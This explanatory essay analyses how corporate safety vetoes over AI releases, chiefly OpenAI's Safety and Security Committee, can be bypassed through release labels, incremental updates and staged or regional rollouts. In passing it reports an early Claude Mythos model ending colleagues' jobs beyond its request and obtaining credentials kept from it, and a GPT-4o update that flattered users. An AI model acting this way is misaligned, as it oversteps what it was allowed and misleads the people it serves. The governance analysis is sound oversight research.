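# How AI safety vetoes can be circumvented without being formally overridden

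## What a safety veto is and how it can fail without being overridden

A safety veto is the right of a body other than management, such as a committee of directors or a joint board with a partner company, to stop the release or use of an AI model on safety grounds. Companies that build large AI models normally leave release decisions to their executives, who are responsible for revenue as well as safety.

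A safety veto is overridden when someone with the authority to overrule it does so openly. It can also fail through what is usually called circumvention, which means reaching the result the veto was meant to control without anyone using or overriding the veto. For example, management may decide that a launch is only a test and needs no review, or a partner that never accepted the veto may ship the model. The committee may also hear about the launch the evening before, when a refusal would break contracts.

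### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has put a safety veto in writing, and the veto's history shows how much its wording matters. The company's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, the month in which the co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike left, as Fortune (2024) reported. At first the committee had no veto. OpenAI (2024) asked it to make recommendations to the full board, beginning with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Its members included five of the company's technical and policy staff and Sam Altman, the chief executive, who therefore sat on the body that was to advise on his own management's launches.

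In September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with three other directors as members. Altman left the committee, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. The committee now had authority to delay a release until the company addressed the committee's safety concerns, though it would exercise this oversight "along with the full board". Company leadership would brief it on safety evaluations for "major model releases".

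OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's standard for severe risks, requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". An internal group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. In an ordinary launch, management therefore decides first, and the SSC's power matters only if it reviews the decision and objects.

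The fullest public statement of that power is a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025 (OpenAI and the California Attorney General, 2025). OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit that controlled the for-profit arm would also control the new corporation. California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state, agreed not to object to the change if OpenAI met the memorandum's terms.

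Under the memorandum, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. He may attend all of that board's meetings as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus any further safety information they receive. The committee oversees "model development and deployment" at the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates". A contract between the nonprofit and the company is to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even where the risk thresholds in the Preparedness Framework would permit the release.

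Two further terms protect this arrangement. When deciding on safety and security, the company's directors and the SSC's members must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit must also give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum sets no number of days for this notice, although it requires 21 days for some other matters, including a change of control of the company and a move of either headquarters out of California. Nothing in the paragraph on the SSC lets the attorney general block a change to the committee's authority.

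Delaware's attorney general secured nearly the same commitments on the committee (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In an interview published a few days later, Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025).

The memorandum describes the committee's power both as an approval right and as a power to halt. The difference matters because an approval right blocks a release until the committee says yes, while a power to halt lets it proceed unless the committee says no. Under a power to halt, a committee that is slow, short of members or unaware of the release has in effect agreed to it. The memorandum leaves the mechanics of the "effective" approval right to a contract that it does not reproduce. In the interview,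 Kolter gave the example of an ability to "request delays", which is weaker than either power, though he may have been speaking loosely.

### Override, circumvention and lawful use of a gap

Suppose the SSC tells OpenAI to hold a model back until the company fixes a flaw, and the nonprofit's full board overrides the committee by voting to release the model anyway. (Whether the board may do so is unclear, since the memorandum has no clause on it.) The override might be the right decision, because committees make mistakes and a company may reasonably want someone above them. An override is distinct because identifiable people have decided against the committee and have to answer for it.

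Suppose instead that the same model reaches the same users because management has classed the launch as a minor update, and minor updates do not go to the committee. The veto was meant to control this result, yet nobody has disobeyed anyone, and nobody has to defend a decision to overrule the committee. This is circumvention, and it need not involve bad faith. For example, a partner company's staff may launch a model without knowing that a veto exists. The definition is based on results because outsiders can sometimes observe them but can rarely establish motives.

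Lawful use of a gap, where the company takes a step that the veto's wording doesn't prohibit, is harder to classify. A veto might cover releases but not use inside the company. If its drafters left internal use out on purpose, because they judged that the danger came from outsiders misusing the model, then a company that uses the model internally isn't circumventing the veto. If they never considered internal use, and the model can do serious harm from inside the company, the veto has failed even though the company complied with its wording. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses this risk by requiring safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal use of any model that reaches "High" in cybersecurity.

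Whether someone broke a rule and whether the veto worked are separate questions, and they often have different answers. In a staged release, a developer gives access to successively larger groups, with a decision before each expansion. This is one of the more sensible ways to find out whether a model is safe, though it can look like a way to split a launch into pieces too small for review.

### The six conditions

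For a veto to change what happens, six things have to be true of the same launch. Each has its own route of attack.

| Condition | Route that attacks it |
|---|---|
| The step is a trigger, an event that obliges management to go to the committee | Management calls the release a test, a preview or a minor update, or keeps the model in internal use |
| Whoever takes the step is a covered entity, a company or person the veto binds | A partner, licensee or affiliate outside the veto ships the model |
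| The committee hears the truth | Management omits or softens test results |
| The committee hears it in time | Management briefs the committee when the launch is already under way |
| Refusal is affordable | Announced dates and signed contracts raise the cost of refusal, meaning what the company loses by a no or a delay |
| The committee still exists and applies an unchanged standard | The board replaces members, narrows powers or loosens the risk thresholds |

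The SSC's published terms are uneven across these conditions.

The trigger for review is vague. In 2024 OpenAI referred to "major model releases", and OpenAI (2025) used nearly the same phrase in a report on its voluntary commitments, without defining "major" either time. The memorandum's "model development and deployment" is broader, but it describes what the committee oversees, not when management must go to the committee for review. The timing matters more now that OpenAI divides a model's life into stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment separately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, shows one way to draw the line. It applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes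 from a model getting round oversight. If management alone decides whether a given step needs review, the committee may never learn that the question arose.

The memorandum is clearer about which entities it covers. OpenAI Group PBC, the company's main operating arm, is plainly one of the "controlled affiliates", since the nonprofit appoints its directors. An independent business that licenses a model would not be one under the ordinary meaning of "controlled". Such a business can still give the public access to the model, as in Microsoft's disputed test of GPT-4 in India.

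Most of what the SSC knows comes from the people it oversees. Company leadership briefs it, and its chair has a right to the information the company's board receives, which is less than what the company's researchers know. OpenAI has begun to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These assessments may give the SSC a second source of information, but they will help the veto only if the findings reach the SSC before a launch. Neither the 2024 announcement nor the memorandum sets a minimum time between briefing and release.

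The mission-only rule is supposed to make it easier for directors to refuse a launch. Under it, a director cannot lawfully vote for a launch to support the share price. But the rule governs only what directors may consider, and a refusal can still lose the company a contract or its lead over a rival. A director could also argue in good conscience that such losses harm the mission, since the mission needs money and influence. OpenAI can evidently bear some refusals. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company chose to withhold its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 on safety grounds.

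The SSC's survival depends on the nonprofit's board, which created it and granted its authorities by a written resolution in September 2024. A board can ordinarily amend its own resolutions, and the main outside check on this is the notice to the attorney general. New members are not in themselves a bad sign. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit now calls itself, added Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had been testing frontier models for the US government, and described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

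### How the conditions combine

A chain of six conditions is weaker than any of its links. Suppose each one holds in 90% of launches and that the failures are independent, so that the failure of one makes no other more or less likely. The chance that all six hold is then 0.9 multiplied by itself six times:

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

If a veto depends on six parts that fail independently, and each part works in 90% of launches, the whole veto works in about 53% of them. For the whole veto to work in 90% of launches, each part would have to work in about 98.3%. Nobody has measured these rates for any real committee, and the 90% figure is only illustrative.

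The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because one management controls several of the conditions. At most companies the same executives decide whether a step needs review, prepare the briefing, pick the launch date and sign the contracts with partners. These conditions will probably all be met if the executives have no quarrel with the committee, but all come under pressure at once if the executives badly want to ship a model the committee might stop.

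On average, this makes all six conditions more likely to hold together, but the average is misleading. Suppose that in four launches out of five management is relaxed and each condition holds 98% of the time, while in the fifth management is determined to ship and each holds only 58% of the time. Each condition still holds in 90% of launches overall (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90). If failures are independent within each group, all six hold in about 72% of launches, up from 53%. But when management is determined to ship, which is when a veto is needed, all six hold only about 4% of the time. A long run of smooth reviews is therefore weak evidence that the veto will work in the next contested one.

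The calculation is too harsh in treating every condition as all or nothing, because real committees can sometimes make up for a failure. A committee that learns of a launch late may still stop it, and one that gets an overly favorable briefing may learn the truth from an employee or a journalist. How much such sources help depends on how independent they themselves are of management.

### What is not public about the committee

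An outsider has little basis for estimating the real numbers for the SSC, because neither OpenAI's 2024 announcements nor the memorandum gives the committee's quorum (the number of members who must be present for a valid decision) or its voting rule. The memorandum refers to the 2024 resolution and the contract that creates the approval right, but attaches neither. It requires OpenAI to send the contract to the attorney general, but does not require OpenAI to publish it.

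The record of decisions is also not public. When the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, he declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, as O'Brien reported. There are decent reasons for confidentiality, since directors speak more freely in private and a published refusal could help attackers find a model's weaknesses. But it also means outsiders can't distinguish a committee that has never needed to refuse from one that management bypasses.

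In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains at length why the company believed its safeguards were sufficient, and its *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the tests on launch day. Neither post mentions the SSC, so readers learn only what the company concluded. The committee may well have reviewed the launch, and OpenAI may have reported this elsewhere.

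Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the 2025 commitments could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) asked the world to judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far, outsiders can verify little of either from the SSC's reviews.

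## Calling a release a preview, a test or a minor update

If a rule requires a safety committee to review "major" releases, somebody first has to decide which releases are major. When management decides that a launch isn't major, it has no duty to brief the committee, the committee has nothing to vote on, and often nobody records a reason. Whoever makes this decision can prevent a review, and so has more control over the veto than the committee's members do.

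A label can be enough to circumvent a safety veto. Suppose the head of product calls the next model a preview. To stop the launch, the safety committee must hear about it from someone else, then establish that a preview counts as a release before it can discuss whether the model is safe.

Chatbot developers change their models often, to fix faults or adjust the tone, and a handful of part-time directors can't examine every change, so they need some way to filter which ones they review. Labels such as "preview" and "minor update" are quick to apply and often accurate. But they tend to describe what management intends or expects, while the risk depends on what the model can do and how many people can use it.

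### GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board

The best-documented dispute over whether a release fell within the scope of safety review concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. At the time, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, reviewed OpenAI's releases. Details of the dispute emerged in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company and its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

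Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went to the DSB.

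Murati said that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", which leaves some room for an innocent explanation. GPT-4 Turbo was a variant of a model already on the market, and a lawyer might have given Altman a loose first opinion that it needed no new review. Murati nonetheless testified that the statement was false. She now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and she complained in the same deposition that Altman had undermined her. But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors who dismissed him for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

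In autumn 2023 Sutskever sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo with a section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", but that section repeats Murati's account and can't confirm it. When lawyers questioned Sutskever in October 2025, he said that the section's screenshots all came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and he had come to realise that he didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes a 2025 Atlantic article, based on more than 90 interviews, that describes Altman in this period as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". Some of that reporting may also be based on Murati's complaints.

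Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, presented a more serious version to the jury when he questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. Molo's assumption was not evidence, and it conflicts with Murati's testimony that the review took place.

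Altman's answers were general. On cross-examination, Molo listed Murati, Sutskever and two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, as witnesses who had accused Altman under oath of lying to them or misleading them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but disagreed, and he attributed his 2023 dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He also testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board (KTVU, *Live updates*), and he answered "No" when Molo asked whether he told lies to advance his business interests (WIRED, *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*). None of these three reports mentions him addressing what the legal department said about GPT-4 Turbo. Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit before safety, but he joined the board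 in August 2024, well after the episode.

The verdict didn't settle the question either. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that the time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk's claims were in time only if the harm occurred after cut-off dates in 2021 or 2022, depending on the claim, so the jury didn't need to decide what Altman told Murati in 2023. Musk said he would appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal as under way, but that appeal is in a separate trade-secrets case brought by his company xAI.

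On Murati's account, this was an attempted circumvention that failed. The company's lawyers were asked whether the DSB had to review the model, and the chief executive, who wanted to ship products, relayed their answer to her. If she had trusted it, the DSB would have had no chance to refuse the release. The review happened because one senior executive checked the claim and, when the answers differed, chose to have the model reviewed.

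### ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Toner, who was a director at the time, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's (2024) request for comment on the interview. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had since joined the board, then replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation. They also wrote that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months.

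Shivon Zilis, another director in 2022, supported Toner on the main point. According to Khaleej Times, she testified at the trial that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she isn't a neutral witness. But Taylor and Summers did not claim the board had been told.

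Their reply and Toner's complaint can both be true because they concern different things. Developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 through a programming interface since March 2022, so the core technology was not new. But OpenAI had trained it further for dialogue and put it on a free public website. A trigger based on a model's capabilities might not have covered the launch, while one based on audience size would have.

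The label also seems to have been sincere. The Atlantic reported that some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. If even the staff underestimated the audience tenfold, management may honestly have thought the launch too small to mention. So a rule aimed only at bad faith would not have helped.

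Toner complained that the board wasn't given notice of the release. The case shows how a body responsible for a company can be unaware of its most important release, but it doesn't show anyone evading a veto, since there is no sign that the board had a formal veto over product launches in 2022.

### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Google used a different label, "experimental", when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to developers and paying subscribers on 25 March 2025. Within days it opened the model to users of the free Gemini app. Google did not publish the model card, a document that reports a model's tests and limits, until mid-April. Before then, Tulsee Doshi, a Google product director, told TechCrunch that the company had not published a card because the release was experimental. She said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way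 and gather feedback, and that the card would come when the model was generally available. She added that Google had already done safety testing, including adversarial tests in which people try to make a model misbehave.

If Doshi was right about the testing, the label only delayed publication. For about three weeks, the public could use the model, but outside researchers had to take Google's word that it was safe. Her argument would be stronger if access had stayed limited. A limited release with real safeguards is a recognised safety practice, but a free app with a mass audience has few limits of any kind.

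OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the report on safety tests and safeguards that it usually publishes with a significant model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (roughly, one of the most capable models of the day) and would not get a separate card. A month later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the reason was that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and did not surpass OpenAI's o3 model in intelligence.

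This argument is reasonable, because a weaker model probably adds little danger if a stronger one has passed its safety tests and is already available to the public. But the comparison has to be with a model that was reviewed under similar conditions, and o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1. A model can also be well behind its developer's best and still be much better than its predecessor at a task that matters for safety. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of practical programming, against 33.2% for GPT-4o, the model it improved on.

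A relative label also weakens over time. Each new flagship raises the threshold for a full report, so a model that would have needed one this year can ship without one next year, even though it is just as capable of doing harm.

Neither case is known to have involved a committee. Google and OpenAI owed the public a document, under voluntary promises or by custom, and the label was their reason for delaying or omitting it. OpenAI's SSC existed in April 2025 and had a right to briefings on "major model releases", but the company has not said whether it counted GPT-4.1 as one. If OpenAI used the same test for briefing the committee as for publishing the document, the committee would not have been briefed.

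### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including plans that could hurt them. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

In its second account, from 2 May, OpenAI said that the update did well in automated tests and that a small trial group of users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try out a model by hand before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so it had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague unease. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision. It had not announced the change in advance because it expected the update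 to be fairly subtle.

The update still went through a review, but the label affected how seriously people took the warning. Testers' doubts about a new flagship model would probably have reached senior management, whereas doubts about a routine update are easy to outvote. OpenAI's account doesn't mention the SSC. The company said it would in future treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative, and would tell users about subtle updates too.

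OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a related difficulty. The April 2025 version covers new frontier models, and incremental updates if they bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. This rule works if the company runs quick tests on every update and saves the full evaluation for those that show such an increase. If it skips the tests because an update is incremental, it won't find out whether the full evaluation was needed. Sycophancy also isn't a capability in this sense, so the April update could have passed even a careful check of this kind.

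### What three laws count as a release

"Research preview" describes the purpose of a launch, "experimental" its stage, "not a frontier model" the model's rank, and "routine update" the size of the change, so a policy that bans only one of these labels leaves the other three available. Legislators have faced the same problem, and their definitions are useful models for defining when a veto applies, although none of the three laws below requires an outside body to approve a model before release. They require risk assessments, documentation or published reports.

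California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act began imposing duties on developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, in August 2025.

| Law | What counts as a release | Testing and research | Modified versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software | Exempt if the primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model | A "substantially modified" version needs a new report |
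| New York, RAISE Act as first passed in June 2025 | Much the same, plus the developer's own use of the model | Exempt for training, development and evaluation; accredited colleges exempt for academic research | Covers models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million |
| EU AI Act | First supply on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | Research and testing before that point exempt, but not testing in real-world conditions | The developer's later versions normally count as the same model, with continuing duties |

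New York's legislature later rewrote the RAISE Act, and amendments signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's text. The original wording is still instructive. By counting a developer's own use as deployment, it would have reached models that never leave the building. (Distillation, in the last column, means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.)

Under California's exemption, a developer may give a model to outsiders without "deploying" it if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The definition doesn't limit how many outsiders get access or for how long. This is sensible for a contract with a testing laboratory, but a company could stretch the exemption to cover a public preview, since it can always say that it wants to learn from users. A court would probably doubt this if there were millions of users and some were paying. However, the developer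 makes the first decision, and a court might not see the case until years later, if ever.

The EU definition is harder to avoid with a label. It covers models that a company supplies in the course of a commercial activity, and expressly includes those supplied free of charge. A free research preview from a commercial developer would therefore normally count, regardless of what the company hoped to learn from it. The exemption for models developed solely for scientific research does not cover a model that later powers a product, because its purpose is no longer solely scientific. Makers of medical tests have used research-only labels in a similar way.

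California's statute leaves less to opinion about what counts as "frontier" than OpenAI's usage did. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run as well as later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Under this definition, a model remains a frontier model when a better one appears. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger. A small model trained with better methods can be more capable than an older, larger one and still fall below the threshold.

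California leaves large developers part of the decision about which updates require a new report. The statute does not define "substantially modified", but it requires these developers to explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough. They can still choose a lenient test, but having to publish it in advance makes it harder to invent a reason to exempt a particular launch. The reporting duties in the same laws may also help outsiders notice a wrong classification.

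The European Commission took another approach in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. Whatever a developer does to a model after its main training run normally counts as part of the same model's life, so an update doesn't create a new release. Throughout that life, the developer must keep the documentation current and, if the model is among the most powerful, manage its risks. This is a reasonable way for a law to make the label irrelevant. A committee with a veto would find it harder to use, because a veto needs a definite moment when the committee can say no.

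### Splitting a large change into small ones

Even a precise numerical trigger fails if it compares each release with the wrong predecessor. Suppose a committee must review any model that scores at least 10% higher than the previous release on an agreed measure of capability. Management ships five updates, each 8% better than the one before. No update reaches 10%, so the committee reviews none of them. The gains compound:

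1.08⁵ ≈ 1.47

The fifth update is about 47% more capable than the last model the committee saw. Management need not have planned this, since a team that improves its product every few weeks will produce the same pattern.

The repair is to measure from the last reviewed model. In the table, the model that the committee last reviewed scores 100.

| Update | Score | Gain over previous release | Gain over last reviewed model | Review due under the second rule |
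|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108.0 | 8% | 8% | No |
| 2 | 116.6 | 8% | 16.6% | Yes |
| 3 | 126.0 | 8% | 8% | No |
| 4 | 136.0 | 8% | 16.6% | Yes |
| 5 | 146.9 | 8% | 8% | No |

The second update now triggers a review. If the committee approves it, that model becomes the new baseline and the fourth update triggers the next review. Management can still ship improvements without asking the committee, but the total gain since the last review stays below 10%, whereas the first rule sets no limit on it.

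This is a simple aggregation rule, which counts several small steps together, and it requires fairly little extra work. The committee does two reviews instead of none, and three of the five updates go out without delay. Smaller updates add few reviews. At 3% each, only every fourth one would trigger a review, because 1.03⁴ is about 1.13. The main burden is that the developer must run the same tests on every update and keep the results comparable.

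Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used this baseline in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A preliminary check compared a new model with the last one that had received a comprehensive assessment. The policy required another comprehensive assessment if the new model was "notably more capable", which it tied to a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also required one once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, even if no single step was large.

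The choice of measure matters as much as the baseline. A model that already answers 92% of a test's questions correctly can't improve its score by 10%, because that would take it above 100%. An average over many tasks can also hide a sharp improvement at the one that worries the committee, such as finding security holes in software. A better trigger would track several dangerous abilities separately and require review when any of them passes its limit. But more triggers mean more false alarms, and a committee that receives too many will be tempted to approve releases without proper review.

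If the committee had measured only capability, it would not have caught the GPT-4o update, whatever baseline it used. The new version was about as capable as the old one but much more willing to agree with its users.

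## Staged and regional release: safety practice or evasion

A developer can release a model to its audience in stages as easily as it can split an update into parts. It might give a new model to fifty companies in spring, two hundred in summer and the public in autumn. A safety committee that reviews only large launches may find that none of these stages qualifies. But a rule that discouraged staged release would probably do more harm than the evasion it prevented.

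### The case for releasing in stages

Real use reveals faults that tests miss. In February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, before letting staff use an early version widely. The model passed this review of its behaviour, the company's first of this kind, but early versions then caused trouble in daily work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a researcher asked one of them to end a single evaluation job, and it ended all similar jobs that colleagues were running. In several other cases, the model obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it.

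Anthropic wrote that it had not known about this level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. Its automated tests were poor at imitating long working sessions on networked computers, where the behaviour occurred.

Staging also limits harm. If a fault hurts one user in a thousand, it hurts about five people in a group of 5,000 and about 100,000 in a group of 100 million. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it from a small group with little disruption.

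Early access to a model like Mythos also lets defenders repair their software before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2026. But restricting access also leaves most defenders without the model for as long as the restriction lasts. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need access to the best defensive tools.

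### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model much weaker than today's. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, so it published only the smallest version in February. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 was harmless but that the concern was highly reasonable at the time.

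OpenAI released GPT-2 by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone could keep a copy, so the company could postpone the next stage but not take back the previous one. Mythos and Astra run on servers that their developers or cloud partners control, so those companies can end access.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The terms limited both groups to cybersecurity work. Anthropic used automatic classifiers to monitor for misuse, such as writing computer worms, but not to block it, because it did not want to obstruct vetted defenders. The company promised a public report within 90 days and said it had no plans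 to make Mythos Preview generally available.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. By then it had spent several weeks working with its partners, the security industry and the US government. It said general access would require highly robust safeguards against misuse, which as far as it knew no developer had yet built.

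Anthropic itself made these decisions. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model from the public. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a company official, had the final say on how the model changed Anthropic's published risk assessment. Mowshowitz wrote that "we" could decide on broader access once the first results were in, then asked who counted as "we". When a restriction is voluntary, the people who run the company decide on broader access.

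OpenAI's rollout of GPT-6 Astra was faster. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on Astra where stricter security controls were not met, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also introduced behavioural tests that could block internal use, and a period of restricted use before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says this internal experience helped shape the safeguards for the public launch.

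On 3 September OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explained that the first stage was meant to let businesses deal with vulnerabilities.

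A few days is very little time for that. Anthropic had reported in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws rather than finding them. Most of the protection in Astra's launch came from limits on what ordinary users could do with the model. Only a small group of testers got its advanced cybersecurity functions at first, with wider access for defenders to come later. OpenAI reported that in tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters and monitors were meant to catch what the model let through.

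### How staging can bypass a veto

Suppose a committee must approve every "major release". Management gives a model to 50 companies without asking, on the grounds that a release to 50 companies is not major. Product managers then raise the number every few weeks as servers become available, and they treat each increase as a routine operating decision. No one has to ask the committee even when the model opens to the public, because by then thousands of businesses depend on it and the last step looks like a formality.

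Even careful companies are unclear about whether a first stage is a release. In its system card, Anthropic wrote that it had decided to release Mythos Preview to a small number of partners. In a footnote a few pages later, it wrote that the model "has not been released". Both usages are normal English, but the choice can matter because Anthropic, by its own summary of its policy, must publish a discussion of the risks if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. It published one on 7 April, after many partners had been using the model for several weeks. If their early access was a release, the discussion came late, and if it was not, some of the world's largest software companies could use the model before the duty applied.

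There is no sign that Anthropic exploited this ambiguity, and it published far more about Mythos than a company trying to avoid scrutiny would. A less careful developer could exploit the same ambiguity deliberately.

Management can also bypass a committee that did approve the first stage. A committee might reasonably accept release to 1,000 users because any harm would be small. If it records only that it approved the model, management can cite that approval when opening the model to 100 million. The committee has to specify how many people its approval covers, and which people.

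A model becomes harder to withdraw as more people use it, though withdrawal is rarely impossible if the model runs on the developer's servers. OpenAI pulled its flattering GPT-4o update from ChatGPT within days, but it had an older version to put back. Anthropic had little choice when it cut off access to Mythos 5, a successor of Mythos Preview, because the US government had issued an export control directive. *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption and later restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A committee that wants to withdraw a popular model on suspicion, with no substitute and no legal order, has to justify all of the disruption itself.

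### Regional launch order

A company can also stage a release by country. It may launch first where the law requires less, or delay a launch where the law requires more work. These look identical from outside, because people in the less regulated country get the model first either way.

In May 2023, Google opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries but not to the European Union, where it arrived in July. Between the two launches, Ireland's data protection regulator said that Google had not yet given it a required privacy assessment, and Google improved its explanations and user controls. For Europeans, the delay did what the law intended. People in the other countries had already had access to Bard for two months, but Google had not evaded a veto, because the Irish regulator had no authority over launches outside the EU.

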